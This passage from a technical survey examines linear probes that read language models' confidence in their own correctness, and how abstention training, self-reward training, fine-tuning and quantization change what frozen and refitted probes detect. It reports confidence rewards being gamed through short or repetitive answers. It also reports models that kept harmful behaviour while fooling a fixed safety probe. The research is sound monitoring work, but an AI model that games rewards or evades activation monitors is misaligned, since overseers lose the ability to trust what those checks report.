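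The real correlation depends on how much training changed the answers and the scores. To estimate the standard error, evaluators can draw 1,000 questions with replacement, compute the difference between the checkpoints from their scores and grades on those questions, and repeat this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the differences estimates the standard error, even though the two checkpoints have different labels.

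### What happened when models trained on their own confidence

The closest large experiments rewarded models for confidence or agreement with themselves, not for a probe score. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems with five such rewards:

| Reward | What earns a high reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Matching the most common of several sampled answers | Slow decline |
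| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of the answer's token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens produced | Repetitive text |

Each extra token lowers a product of probabilities, so the model learned to stop early. If the score were an average instead, the model could raise it by padding the answer with predictable repetitions.

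Training with majority voting at first matched or beat training on gold labels. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy on the three competition benchmarks fell. Changing the training settings mostly affected when this happened. With the most stable combination of settings that He and colleagues found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

They explain this as sharpening. A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behavior. Real updates are smaller, but they also raise these odds, whether the answer is right or wrong. On one problem, the most common answer rose from 6.6 percent of the samples at the first step to 99 percent after 50 steps. When He and colleagues used one of the entropy rewards to train on 25 problems, one at a time, the model's top answer switched between right and wrong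 on only three.

The share of correct rewards also fell, but partly because the model's answers became more alike. Suppose eight sampled answers are all wrong and three of them agree. Those three get a reward they don't deserve, and the other five correctly get none, so five of the eight rewards are right. If the model later gives the same wrong answer all eight times, none of the rewards is right, even though the most common answer was wrong in both cases.

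In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by measuring the share of training questions on which the majority answer was right. In Qwen3 models of three sizes, this share kept falling before performance dropped sharply. When they used gold labels to find the questions with a wrong majority answer and gave those questions no weight in training, performance stayed stable. This is good evidence that wrong labels caused the collapse.

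Training on internal agreement can also improve accuracy. He et al. saw no collapse with 128 training problems or fewer, and accuracy on other problems improved even when nearly all the majority answers in a set of 32 were wrong. In another experiment, majority-vote training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 30 competition problems to 68.1 percent, compared with 50.8 percent for a vote over 1,024 answers from the original model. The model had trained on those 30 problems, though without their reference answers, so this is weaker evidence than a held-out test would give.

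A probe's early success is therefore a poor guide to its performance later in training too, because its signal comes from a model that training is changing. Gold labels can show when the probe's scores stop tracking accuracy.

The sharpening argument applies less well to a probe fitted on gold labels than to a majority vote. A majority vote always rewards the model's most common answer, even when it is wrong, whereas the probe can give that answer a low score unless it mainly tracks how consistent the model's outputs are. Prasad and colleagues' reward probes also read the untrained model's activations, so the trained model could not raise its reward just by becoming more confident, as it might with a loss on its own activations. It could still learn to write text that the probes score too highly.

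Both studies measured accuracy on reasoning problems and did not train models to abstain. A model can become less accurate and still identify which questions it gets wrong, so the collapses they report don't show a loss of self-knowledge.

Wang and colleagues also tried something close to a correctness probe updated with gold labels. A small neural network used the model's final-layer activations, along with the lengths of its answers and how much they agreed, to predict whether the majority answer was right. Training kept the majority answers that the network rated most likely to be right. A second network selected other questions to get gold labels, up to 20 percent of the total, and training dropped the rest. Both networks learned from the new gold labels after each round.

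With this method, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 43.6 percent on six math benchmarks. It averaged 36.5 percent with majority voting and 44.6 percent with gold labels on every question. When a random 20 percent of questions received gold labels and the rest used majority answers, the average was only 35.5 percent. The gain therefore depended on choosing which questions to label and which to drop. Wang and colleagues did not test a version with frozen networks, so it is unclear how much the regular updates contributed.

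## Whether the signal follows accuracy, consistency or the question's topic

A probe can agree well with fresh gold labels without carrying any information about whether a particular answer is right, as long as it detects something that usually accompanies right answers.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On 600 of them, it gives the same answer nearly every time, and it gets 500 of those right. Its answers to the other 400 vary, and it gets 100 of those right. A probe that detects only whether the model's answers are consistent has an AUROC of 0.79 across all 1,000 questions. But the probe gives the same score to every answer in the consistent group, so its AUROC there is 0.5 and it can't flag any of the 100 wrong answers.

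The arithmetic is the same if the 600 questions are about history and the 400 about chemistry, or if the easier questions happen to be shorter. Training can change how consistently a model answers without improving its self-knowledge. The majority-vote rewards that He and colleagues tested made models more consistent in both their right and wrong answers, and a probe that measures consistency would have given both higher scores.

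### What models learn when they train to predict their own accuracy

Yax and colleagues tested which signal such training produces. They used ten open-weight models and five sets of multiple-choice questions: exam questions with four or ten options (MMLU-Pro), medical questions with four (MedMCQA), and arithmetic with four or ten. The models answered without reasoning first. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its output consistency is:

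C = 1 − H / log M

Consistency is C = 1 − H/log M, where M is the number of options and H = −Σ p log p is the entropy of the probabilities p that the model gives them. C is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts all its probability on one. With four options, a model that gives one of them 97 percent and the others 1 percent each has a consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and at most 0.01 if it is wrong.

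The researchers added adapters (small sets of trainable weights) to each model and a linear probe at its final layer. They trained both together to predict the original model's accuracy before it answered. This was not abstention training, because the adapted copy could no longer answer questions. For the same reason, the labels could not go out of date. The researchers used each topic for either training or testing, but not both. For the exam questions, they trained on eleven subjects, such as physics and law, and tested on computer science, history and philosophy.

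Before training, the researchers asked the models to state their chance of being right as a percentage. These percentages had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.04), while the trained probe's scores had a correlation of 0.73. But the models wrote the percentages, whereas the probe read activations, so the difference combines the effect of training with the effect of changing the measurement method. Fitting a probe on the models before training would have separated the two effects.

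To find out what the scores followed, Yax and colleagues calculated:

Δr = r(score, accuracy) − r(score, consistency)

A positive value means that the score follows accuracy more closely than consistency. These are the averages across models:

| Training questions | Test questions | Δr |
|---|---|---|
| Exam or medical | Held-out topics from the same dataset | −0.12 |
| Exam or medical | Held-out topics from all five datasets | −0.13 |
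| Arithmetic | Held-out arithmetic from the same dataset | +0.27 |
| Arithmetic | Held-out exam and medical topics | −0.14 |

A score with a negative Δr can still be useful. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, the score had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. But it was high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never fell below 25 percent, although the model's accuracy often did.

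We would expect this if the probe could detect only consistency. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options has an accuracy of exactly 25 percent, and average accuracy normally rises as the model becomes more consistent. Training such a probe on squared error teaches it to predict the average accuracy at each level of consistency, so it gives confident mistakes the same high score as confident right answers.

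The arithmetic result is weaker than it looks because the test questions were similar to the training questions. The held-out category was multiplication by a one-digit number, while the training set included harder multiplication and easy addition and subtraction. Yax and colleagues also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions lay from its 100 nearest training questions, using a separate model that places similar texts close together. The greater the distance, the more the score followed consistency instead of accuracy (r = 0.49). They suggest that the models had learned how well they do on particular kinds of question, much as an outside observer could.

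The consistency signal appeared first. On the exam and medical questions, the accuracy signal later became stronger than it, but only on the questions used for training. Longer training can therefore improve the score on the training questions without improving it elsewhere.

The researchers repeated everything with the probe halfway through the network to check whether consistency could have leaked into it from the final layer, which a model uses to compute its answer probabilities. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Δr stayed at −0.13 on exam and medical questions but dropped to 0.02 on arithmetic. The consistency signal is therefore present well before the output, while the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic disappeared at the earlier layer.

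### Recalling something is not the same as being right

A model may produce a false answer by the same process as a true one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to an association with the person. If it was smaller, they called the error unassociated. Their example of an associated error is a model saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city it strongly associates with him.

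They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Association-driven errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Consistency of five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| How often people look up the person on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

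Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is true. Some of the contrast arises because they sorted the errors by an internal measurement, but the Wikipedia figures, which were not used in the sorting, show the same pattern. However, the probe's 0.69 is well above chance, so the activations hold some information about these errors.

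Only 16 percent of Llama's errors were association-driven, so a single probe with the two AUROCs in the first row would score 0.89 on all errors together, hiding its weakness on the association-driven ones. Among the best-known people, association-driven errors made up about 29 percent of the total. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately.

Training Llama to refuse produced the same difference. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82 percent of new unassociated errors, 28 percent of association-driven errors and 29.5 percent of the questions it had answered correctly. These rates give a d′ of about 1.45 for unassociated errors and about zero for association-driven ones. After training on association-driven errors instead, it refused only 33 percent of new ones.

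Confident errors are common enough to matter. In one setting in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), about 20 percent of a Mistral model's false answers were above the threshold for certainty. *HACK* (2025) points out that a model may make such an error because it never learned the right answer, or may make it despite knowing the right answer.

### Whether confident mistakes are visible from inside

Yax and colleagues argue that output consistency may be the best signal a model has, because its only access to the truth is through what it has learned, and its training text contains errors. A model can learn a false claim as firmly as a true one, and then nothing inside it would mark the mistake. The researchers also note that consistency was the signal that carried over to new topics, although it was less precise.

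This argument is strong for false beliefs but weaker for the other errors that *HACK* describes, where the model encodes the right answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, probably because BMW has an engine called the B58. A linear probe applied to the question together with each candidate answer scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.47 and "BMW" at 0.02.

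They measured this on about 1,700 questions and three models. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the reference answer if it was missing, and paired right answers with wrong ones. They then calculated the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. The probe beat every score based on the model's output probabilities. It outperformed the best of them by a relative 40 percent on average, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

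This measure resembles an AUROC computed within a single question. Topic and wording can't raise the score because they are the same for every candidate answer. The test only works for probes applied to an answer, since a probe applied at the end of the question gives every candidate the same score. This also limits the conflict with Yax and colleagues, whose probe scored the question as a whole rather than a particular answer.

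The *Inside-Out* probe also differed in its training examples. Gekhman and colleagues explain how the choice of wrong answers could affect what a probe learns:

| Training examples | What the probe may learn |
|---|---|
| Reference answers and invented wrong answers | How likely the model is to produce an answer |
| The model's own answers, graded | Whether the model knows the answer to the question |
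| A right and a wrong answer to questions the model can answer | Whether this particular answer is right |

They used the third method, taking the model's usual answer as the right one and sampling until the model gave a wrong one. They did not test whether the other two methods have these effects.

Most probes in abstention training use the second method. It may go wrong because a model's right answers come mostly from questions it knows and its wrong answers mostly from questions it doesn't. This is not necessarily a defect for abstention, since whether the model knows the answer is close to what should decide a refusal. But such a probe would be trained on few examples of a model getting a question wrong despite knowing the answer, so it would be unlikely to learn to recognize them.

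### New topics and confident answers

No single test separates these signals. If each probe read only one of them, this is roughly what evaluators would see:

| What the probe reads | AUROC on new topics | AUROC on confident answers | Lead over a text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| How settled the model is | Holds up | Near 0.5 | Usually positive |
| Which topic the question is about | Drops | Above 0.5 if accuracy varies by topic | None |
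| Wording or length | Drops if the wording changes | Above 0.5 if it predicts these errors | None |
| Whether the answer is right | Holds up | Above 0.5 | Positive |

To test a probe on new topics, evaluators have to hold out entire categories, because a random split can put near-copies of a question on both sides. The two sides should also be equally difficult, or a change in accuracy may look like a change in the probe. Yax and colleagues tried 10,000 ways of dividing each dataset's categories and chose the one that came closest to holding out 10 percent of questions with equal accuracy on both sides.

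A stricter test uses datasets the probe was not fitted on. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) fitted correctness probes on each of three question sets and tested them on the other two. The baseline was always guessing the more common outcome. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's accuracy was 18.9 points above the baseline on the original dataset and 15.2 points above it on the others. The probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B did worse than the baseline, on average, on the other datasets.

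Passing this test doesn't rule out consistency, the signal that transferred best for Yax and colleagues. Ruling it out requires a separate score on confident answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) selects the half of the questions on which a model is most confident and subtracts the AUROC of the model's own confidence from the probe's. A positive difference means that the probe picks up information the output doesn't show. On some datasets, the models answered 74 to 83 percent of the confident half correctly, and their own confidence predicted correctness so well that the probe added little.

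To compare two checkpoints, evaluators can measure confidence from option probabilities or repeated answers. They shouldn't select questions by the probe's own score, because that would remove much of the variation they want to test. The precision of the result depends partly on the number of confident mistakes. If 80 percent of the answers in the confident half of 1,000 questions are right, that half contains only 100 mistakes, and an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.65 to 0.75. Training may also change which questions are in the confident half, so evaluators should repeat the comparison on the questions that were in it before training.

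### Baselines that never see the activations

Even on new questions, the text alone may predict whether a model will succeed. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that problem difficulty, the form of the answer and the length of the model's reasoning all predict correctness.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* removes one such feature, prompt length, from the activations. It uses a linear fit to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation vector from prompt length, subtracts the predictions and fits the probe again on what remains. The probe's AUROC fell by only 0.039, to 0.842, still far above the 0.657 for length alone. Three nonlinear models given only the length did no better.

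So length explains little of that probe's success, but the adjustment doesn't control for topic or difficulty, and the 444 programming tasks ranged from easy to hard. The test also used random splits and one model. A classifier given the full task description would have been a stronger baseline.

Kazei used four baselines of this kind. One counted the words in the question, and another used simple features such as length and the year mentioned. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added the question's expected difficulty. The probe had to beat the best of the four.

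Tests often combine well-known older facts with events after the model's training data ends, so a probe can predict most errors by spotting a recent date. To address this, Kazei's benchmark adds obscure older facts, which the model often gets wrong even though they were probably in its training data. On this benchmark, the correctness probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the best baseline by only 2.4 points of accuracy. On the obscure questions alone, it did 2.5 points worse. Both differences were within the noise.

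The same model's refusals also followed the date. It refused 147 questions, all in the category for recent events, and none of the 156 older questions it got wrong. A model like this can appear to have self-knowledge on a test with many questions about recent events, so evaluators should run text baselines on refusals as well as on probe scores.

Results for other models and datasets were better. These are the probe's leads over the best text baseline on two sets of trivia questions, in points of accuracy:

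| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Llama refused far more often, and these labels counted refusals as errors, but its lead was still 20.8 and 17.7 points without the refusals. Size doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Qwen3-4B's lead on PopQA was only 5.8 points. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. If so, abstention training can make correctness easier to read from activations. But the models differ in many other ways, so testing this would require training the same model with and without that stage.

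A stronger baseline also includes everything visible in the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the prompt, the answer's text and format, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers, then measured how much activations added. When models had to recall the codes of cybersecurity techniques and weaknesses, activations raised the AUROC by only 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model. For Qwen, the code it had given was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.98, which left very little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, activations added 0.029 and 0.060.

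Another model's activations can also serve as a baseline. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether one model would be right from another model's activations on the same question. In most cases, this worked about as well on full test sets as using the model's own activations. But the models were right or wrong together on roughly 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of math questions, so a probe could do well by predicting the other model's success.

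They therefore fitted the probes on all training questions and scored them only on test questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions and none in math. Fitting the probes only on such questions would have made the comparison uninformative, because every question one model got wrong would be one the other got right.

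For abstention training, the starting checkpoint can serve as the other model. If its activations predict which of the trained model's answers are right as well as the trained model's own activations do, including on questions where training changed whether the answer was correct, then a high probe score is not evidence that training added to the model's self-knowledge.

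## How to compare a frozen probe with a refitted one

Comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one helps to show whether training moved the activations or removed information about correctness. The full comparison has four scores:

| | Original model's activations | Trained model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted on the original model | Starting score | Frozen probe |
| Probe fitted on the trained model | Backward test | Refitted probe |

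Each column needs its own gold labels. The left column uses grades for the original model's answers, and the right column uses fresh grades for the trained model's answers, including those it gives only when forced to answer. Many published comparisons don't need separate labels because they study probes for things like harmful requests, where the labels don't depend on the model.

The backward test shows whether the new probe's signal existed in the same form before training. If the frozen probe works on the trained model but the new probe fails on the original model, training has probably added a second signal.

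The refitted probe has to be new, because a probe updated during training may have adapted to the model. In one experiment in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a classifier trained together with the model reached a low loss by always predicting that rare words were absent, and a new probe could not detect those words at all.

### Shifts and rotations

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The difference between a random right answer's score and a random wrong answer's score averages 2 and has a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

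AUROC = Φ(2/√2) = Φ(√2) = 0.92

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With a threshold at 0, the probe flags 84 percent of the errors and 16 percent of the right answers.

Suppose training adds 2 to every score. The order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.92, but the old threshold catches only 16 percent of the errors. If half the answers are wrong, the share of questions below the threshold falls from 50 to 8 percent. Someone who looked only at that share would think the model had become far more accurate. Moving the threshold to 2 restores the probe's original performance.

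A rotation does more damage to a frozen probe. Training can turn the line between the centers of the two clouds of activations by an angle θ, but a frozen linear probe still measures position along the old direction. If the clouds are round with a spread of 1, their averages along that direction shrink from ±1 to ±cos θ, and the frozen probe's AUROC becomes Φ(√2 · cos θ). Tsatsos (2026) derives this formula in terms of d′ in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. A refitted probe measures along the new direction, so its AUROC doesn't fall.

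| Change during training | Frozen AUROC | Errors caught at the old threshold | Errors caught after resetting it | Refitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Both clouds shift by +2 | 0.92 | 16% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.76 | 69% | 69% | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.92 |
| The averages move to +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.76 | 69% | 69% | 0.76 |

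Only the refitted probe distinguishes a 60° rotation, which leaves the information intact, from clouds moving closer together, which loses some of it. The frozen probe gives identical results for both.

Real clouds aren't round, so the angle alone is a poor guide to how far the frozen AUROC will fall. Suppose each cloud turns as a whole by 60°, and the activations have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1 in the direction the clouds turn toward. The rotation then also narrows the spread along the old direction, so the frozen AUROC only falls to 0.91. With a standard deviation of 3, it would fall to 0.61. In practice, Tsatsos found no clear relation between the size of the rotation and the change in AUROC.

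### Resetting only the threshold

Before refitting the whole probe, evaluators should keep its weights and reset only the threshold. They should choose the new threshold on one set of freshly graded questions and test it on another. If the probe then catches the same share of errors as before at the same rate of false alarms, its scores had shifted but their ranking was intact.

Such shifts can be large. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, applied frozen probes for harmful requests to fine-tuned models in 72 tests. The AUROC was never below 0.75, but in 49 of them the old threshold classified at most 60 percent of the requests correctly. They reset the threshold for four models, and accuracy then ranged from 45 to 97 percent, so a new threshold was only sometimes enough.

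Both sets of questions should resemble the ones in the final test. In Tsatsos's experiments, a threshold that caught 90 percent of the harmful requests in one dataset caught only 19 to 34 percent in another, even though the model was the same.

### Giving both probes the same chance

A refitted probe can score higher or lower than a frozen one for reasons unrelated to abstention training. Evaluators should therefore fit both probes at the same layer and token position, on the same number of graded answers, and with equally strong regularization (a penalty on large weights). The two models should also receive the same prompt. If only one of them gets an instruction that allows "I don't know", that instruction alone will make their activations differ.

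The number of graded answers can matter a great deal. Take the round clouds again, in a space of d dimensions, and a simple probe that subtracts the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones. With n graded answers, half of them right, random error tilts the probe's direction, and its expected AUROC is roughly:

AUROC ≈ Φ(√2 / √(1 + d/n))

With 4,096 dimensions, this gives 0.88 for 10,000 answers and 0.73 for 1,000. If evaluators fitted the original probe on 10,000 answers but had only 1,000 new grades for the refitted one, information would seem to have been lost even if training had changed nothing. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the gap is probably smaller, but it is safer to refit the original probe on 1,000 answers as well. Kazei compresses the activations to 16 numbers before fitting, which reduces the number of labels needed but discards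 any signal those numbers don't capture.

The same random error makes it risky to compare the probes' weights directly. In this example, two probes fitted on separate sets of 1,000 answers from the same model would point about 79° apart. Directions that far apart can also have similar effects. Kazei used three methods to find a direction for refusal in Qwen3-1.7B. The resulting directions were 50° to 81° apart, but pushing the activations along any of them turned most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal. Comparing the probes' scores on the same test questions is more informative than measuring the angle between them.

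Many researchers standardize activations before fitting a probe by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A frozen probe must keep the original model's averages and standard deviations. Recomputing them on the trained model would undo a uniform shift in the activations and so partly refit the probe.

The choice of layer can also bias the comparison. If evaluators keep the frozen probe at layer 18 but give the refitted probe whichever layer does best on the test questions, the refitted probe gets an unfair advantage. Ravulapalli and Chadha dropped one of their earlier plots because they had chosen its layer by test accuracy.

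### The shuffled-label control

A shuffled-label control shows how much of a score the procedure can produce by itself. Evaluators shuffle the training labels, leave the activations and test labels unchanged, and refit the probe. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this separately for every split of the data. The AUROC should average 0.5. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeated a similar control ten times for each of three copies of a model, and the average accuracies were between 49.8 and 50.2 percent on a task where guessing gives 50 percent.

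The control is most useful for exposing choices made on the test set. With 500 right and 500 wrong test answers, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.018. If evaluators test 30 layers and report the best AUROC, a probe fitted on shuffled labels would average about 0.54, assuming the layers' errors are independent. A rise of 0.03 after refitting would then mean little. Evaluators should run the control on both models and make every choice as they did for the real probe.

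Giving each subject a random label can show whether a probe has memorized topics, which shuffled labels can't. Each subject is labeled "right" or "wrong" at random, and all its questions get that label, in training and in testing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) did the same with words, giving every occurrence of a word the same random label. A probe that does well on the subject labels can recognize the subjects, so some of its score on the real labels may come from recognizing them too. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the usual summary, selectivity, which is the score on the real labels minus the score on the random ones.

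### Reading the outcomes

In this table, a probe "holds" if its AUROC on the trained model is close to the starting score, allowing for sampling error.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The model abstains more at the same discrimination, or acts more on knowledge it already had |
| Falls | Holds | The activations moved, and either of the explanations above may also apply |
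| Falls | Falls | Information was lost, it moved to where the probe can't read it, or the mix of errors changed |
| Holds, falls or rises | Rises | The model knows its limits better, the same knowledge became easier to read, the probe detects refusals, or the mix of errors changed |

If the frozen and refitted probes are both as accurate as before training, training has not made the information harder or easier to read, but the model's behavior may still have changed a lot. Li and Gu found this with probes that predicted whether a question was missing information, rather than whether the model's answer was correct. Behavioral tests are then needed to determine whether the model's refusals improved.

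If the frozen probe's score falls but the refitted probe's does not, the frozen probe's score on the trained model is no longer good evidence about self-knowledge. This is a particular risk when the frozen probe supplied the training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models against fixed probes for harmful behavior. The probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept the behavior, and newly fitted probes could still detect it.

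*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* describes another way to check whether training moved the activations, using a map fitted without labels. Evaluators run the same prompts through both models, fit a map that estimates the original model's activations from the trained model's, and apply the frozen probe to the estimates. If the probe's AUROC recovers, the trained model's activations still contained the information. As a control, evaluators also fit the map on mismatched prompts, which should not restore the AUROC. Because the map is fitted without grades, it is less likely than a refitted probe to pick up a new refusal signal. It still might if the probe's scores decided which questions the model learned to decline, since the refusals would then help predict the old scores.

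When both probes lose accuracy, Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against treating the refitted probe's loss as lost information and the remaining gap between the probes as rotation. In their test of whether a probe could recover facts stated in the prompt, training on code lowered a frozen probe's accuracy from 0.864 to 0.714 and a refitted one's to 0.792. The information behind the refitted probe's loss of 0.072 may have disappeared, moved to another layer, or changed into a form that a linear probe can't read. Fitting a small neural network and trying other layers, on the model before and after training, would test these possibilities.

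The AUROC of both probes can also fall because the model learned to answer questions it used to get wrong. Suppose it gets 600 questions right and 400 wrong. The probe's scores average +1 on the right answers, −2 on 200 obvious errors and 0 on 200 subtle ones. If each group has a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is 0.87. Training then teaches the model the answers to the 200 questions with obvious errors, which now score like its other right answers. The AUROC falls to 0.76, although the probe detects the subtle errors as well as before. To check for this, evaluators can recompute each AUROC on only the questions whose grades didn't change. In this example, the AUROC on those 800 questions is 0.76 both before and after training.

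A small rise in the refitted probe's AUROC is weak evidence that abstention training improved the model's self-knowledge. Tsatsos fitted new probes for harmful requests on eight models derived from four base models by general-purpose training, and each scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the probe on its base model. A second training run on the same questions, with answers in place of the "I don't know" targets, is therefore a useful comparison. If the AUROC rises as much in that run, the abstention targets didn't cause the gain.

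The refitted probe could have ended up with the same weights as the frozen one, so if it does clearly worse on the trained model, the evaluators probably used too few labels or too much regularization.

### When the refitted probe detects refusals

After abstention training, a model has a new internal state when it is about to refuse, and a refitted probe can use this state to predict errors. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction separating true from false statements stayed similar after general post-training, while the direction for refusing harmful requests changed. If refusals for lack of knowledge behave the same way, the refitted probe would find a new signal that the frozen probe would miss.

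In the earlier example, the model would get 600 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all, and it refuses 60 of those and 240 of the other 400. A probe that detects only whether the model is about to refuse has an AUROC of 0.75 against gold labels for all the answers, including forced answers to the refused questions. Because the probe detects only the refusals, this score isn't independent evidence that they are well chosen. If the model instead refused 30 percent of both kinds of question at random, the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.50 against the gold labels, but 0.76 against labels that count refusals as errors.

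The simplest test is to score answered and refused questions separately. A probe that detects only refusals has an AUROC of 0.5 in each group. A probe that detects correctness should stay above 0.5, though usually below its overall score, because the refusals have already separated out some of the uncertain questions. For a fair baseline, evaluators can apply the original probe to the original model's activations on the same two groups of questions.

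A harder test compares refused questions that the model would have got right with answered questions that it got wrong. A probe for correctness should give the refused questions higher scores, while a probe for refusals should give them lower ones. The example has 60 such refused questions and 160 such answered ones, enough to measure an AUROC near 0.5 to within about 0.09. A result below 0.5 could mean that the probe detects the refusal itself, or that the probe and the refusals both depend on the same imperfect signal of uncertainty. Either way, the probe adds little to what the refusals already show.

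In Kazei's tests, Llama 3.2 3B refused 62.9 percent of the PopQA questions, and the correctness probe kept most of its lead over the text baselines when those refusals were excluded. But a separate probe for refusals also beat its text baseline, by 18.4 points of accuracy on PopQA and 25.4 on TriviaQA. The model therefore carried signals of both correctness and refusal, and a refitted probe could have used either. Excluding refusals also leaves the probe untested on the refused questions, which matter most after abstention training.

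To include questions the model would refuse, evaluators can add an instruction that requires an answer, record the activations under this prompt and fit a new probe on them. Both models need the same instruction. If the AUROC stays high, the probe doesn't depend on an upcoming refusal. Evaluators should also check whether a probe can predict, from the new activations, which questions the model refuses under the ordinary prompt. If it can, the signal behind the refusals may still be present, and evaluators still have to score answered and refused questions separately.

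### Information the model may not use

Even if a refitted probe passes these tests, it shows only that a classifier can extract the information, not that the model uses it. The models Lee and colleagues fine-tuned refused almost no harmful requests, yet frozen probes still distinguished those requests from harmless ones.

One way to test whether the probe's direction affects behavior is to push the activations along it and count the refusals. Pushes of the same size in random directions serve as a control, since any large push can disrupt a model. Kazei did this with the direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. In Gemma 2 2B, moderate pushes turned 30 to 40 percent of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20 percent for random directions.

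The result for Qwen3-1.7B was less clear. Pushing the activations along the direction could make every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third of the replies actually refused. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations produced refusals at the same rate, so the direction seems to control how the reply begins more than whether the model declines. As Ravulapalli and Chadha note about their own interventions, even when a push changes the output, it does not show that the model uses that direction without the intervention.

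## What frozen and refitted probes have shown after training

In published comparisons, some probes fitted on the original model still work on the trained one, while others fall to near chance. Most of these probes detect unsafe requests, false statements or missing information rather than whether the model's own answer is right. The comparisons still show how much a probe's performance can change after training that doesn't teach the model to abstain.

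### How often the old probe stops working

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* reports the largest test, which applied frozen linear probes to updated versions of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes detected harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe. Some updates quantized the model, which stores its weights at lower precision. Others used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights, or QLoRA, which does the same with a quantized model.

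| Update | Median change in AUROC | Tests in which AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% |

Every probe started with an AUROC of at least 0.75. After LoRA or QLoRA, about 14 percent ended below 0.70.

These percentages come from few training runs. The 720 LoRA tests combined only six sets of trained matrices, three for each model, with four kinds of probe, six layers and five overlapping samples of probe training data. Separately trained safety adapters gave similar results, but the percentages are still less certain than they would be with 720 independent tests.

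The training topic was a poor predictor of which probes would fail. Safety training left the probe for unsafe requests fairly stable, whereas privacy training did the most damage to the probe for personal information. So we can't tell from the topic alone whether abstention training will damage a correctness probe.

The same training can also damage a probe in one model and spare it in another. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, subtracted the average activation for prompts that lacked the information needed to answer from the average for prompts that contained it. They scored new prompts along this direction. They also used LoRA to train two Qwen2.5 models on αNLI, a task about choosing the more plausible of two explanations, without any abstention targets. These are the direction's AUROCs on αNLI and on HellaSwag, a dataset about how a passage continues:

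| Model size and test | Before training | After training | After a label-free map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, αNLI | 0.962 | 0.811 | 0.962 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, HellaSwag | 0.919 | 0.784 | 0.888 |
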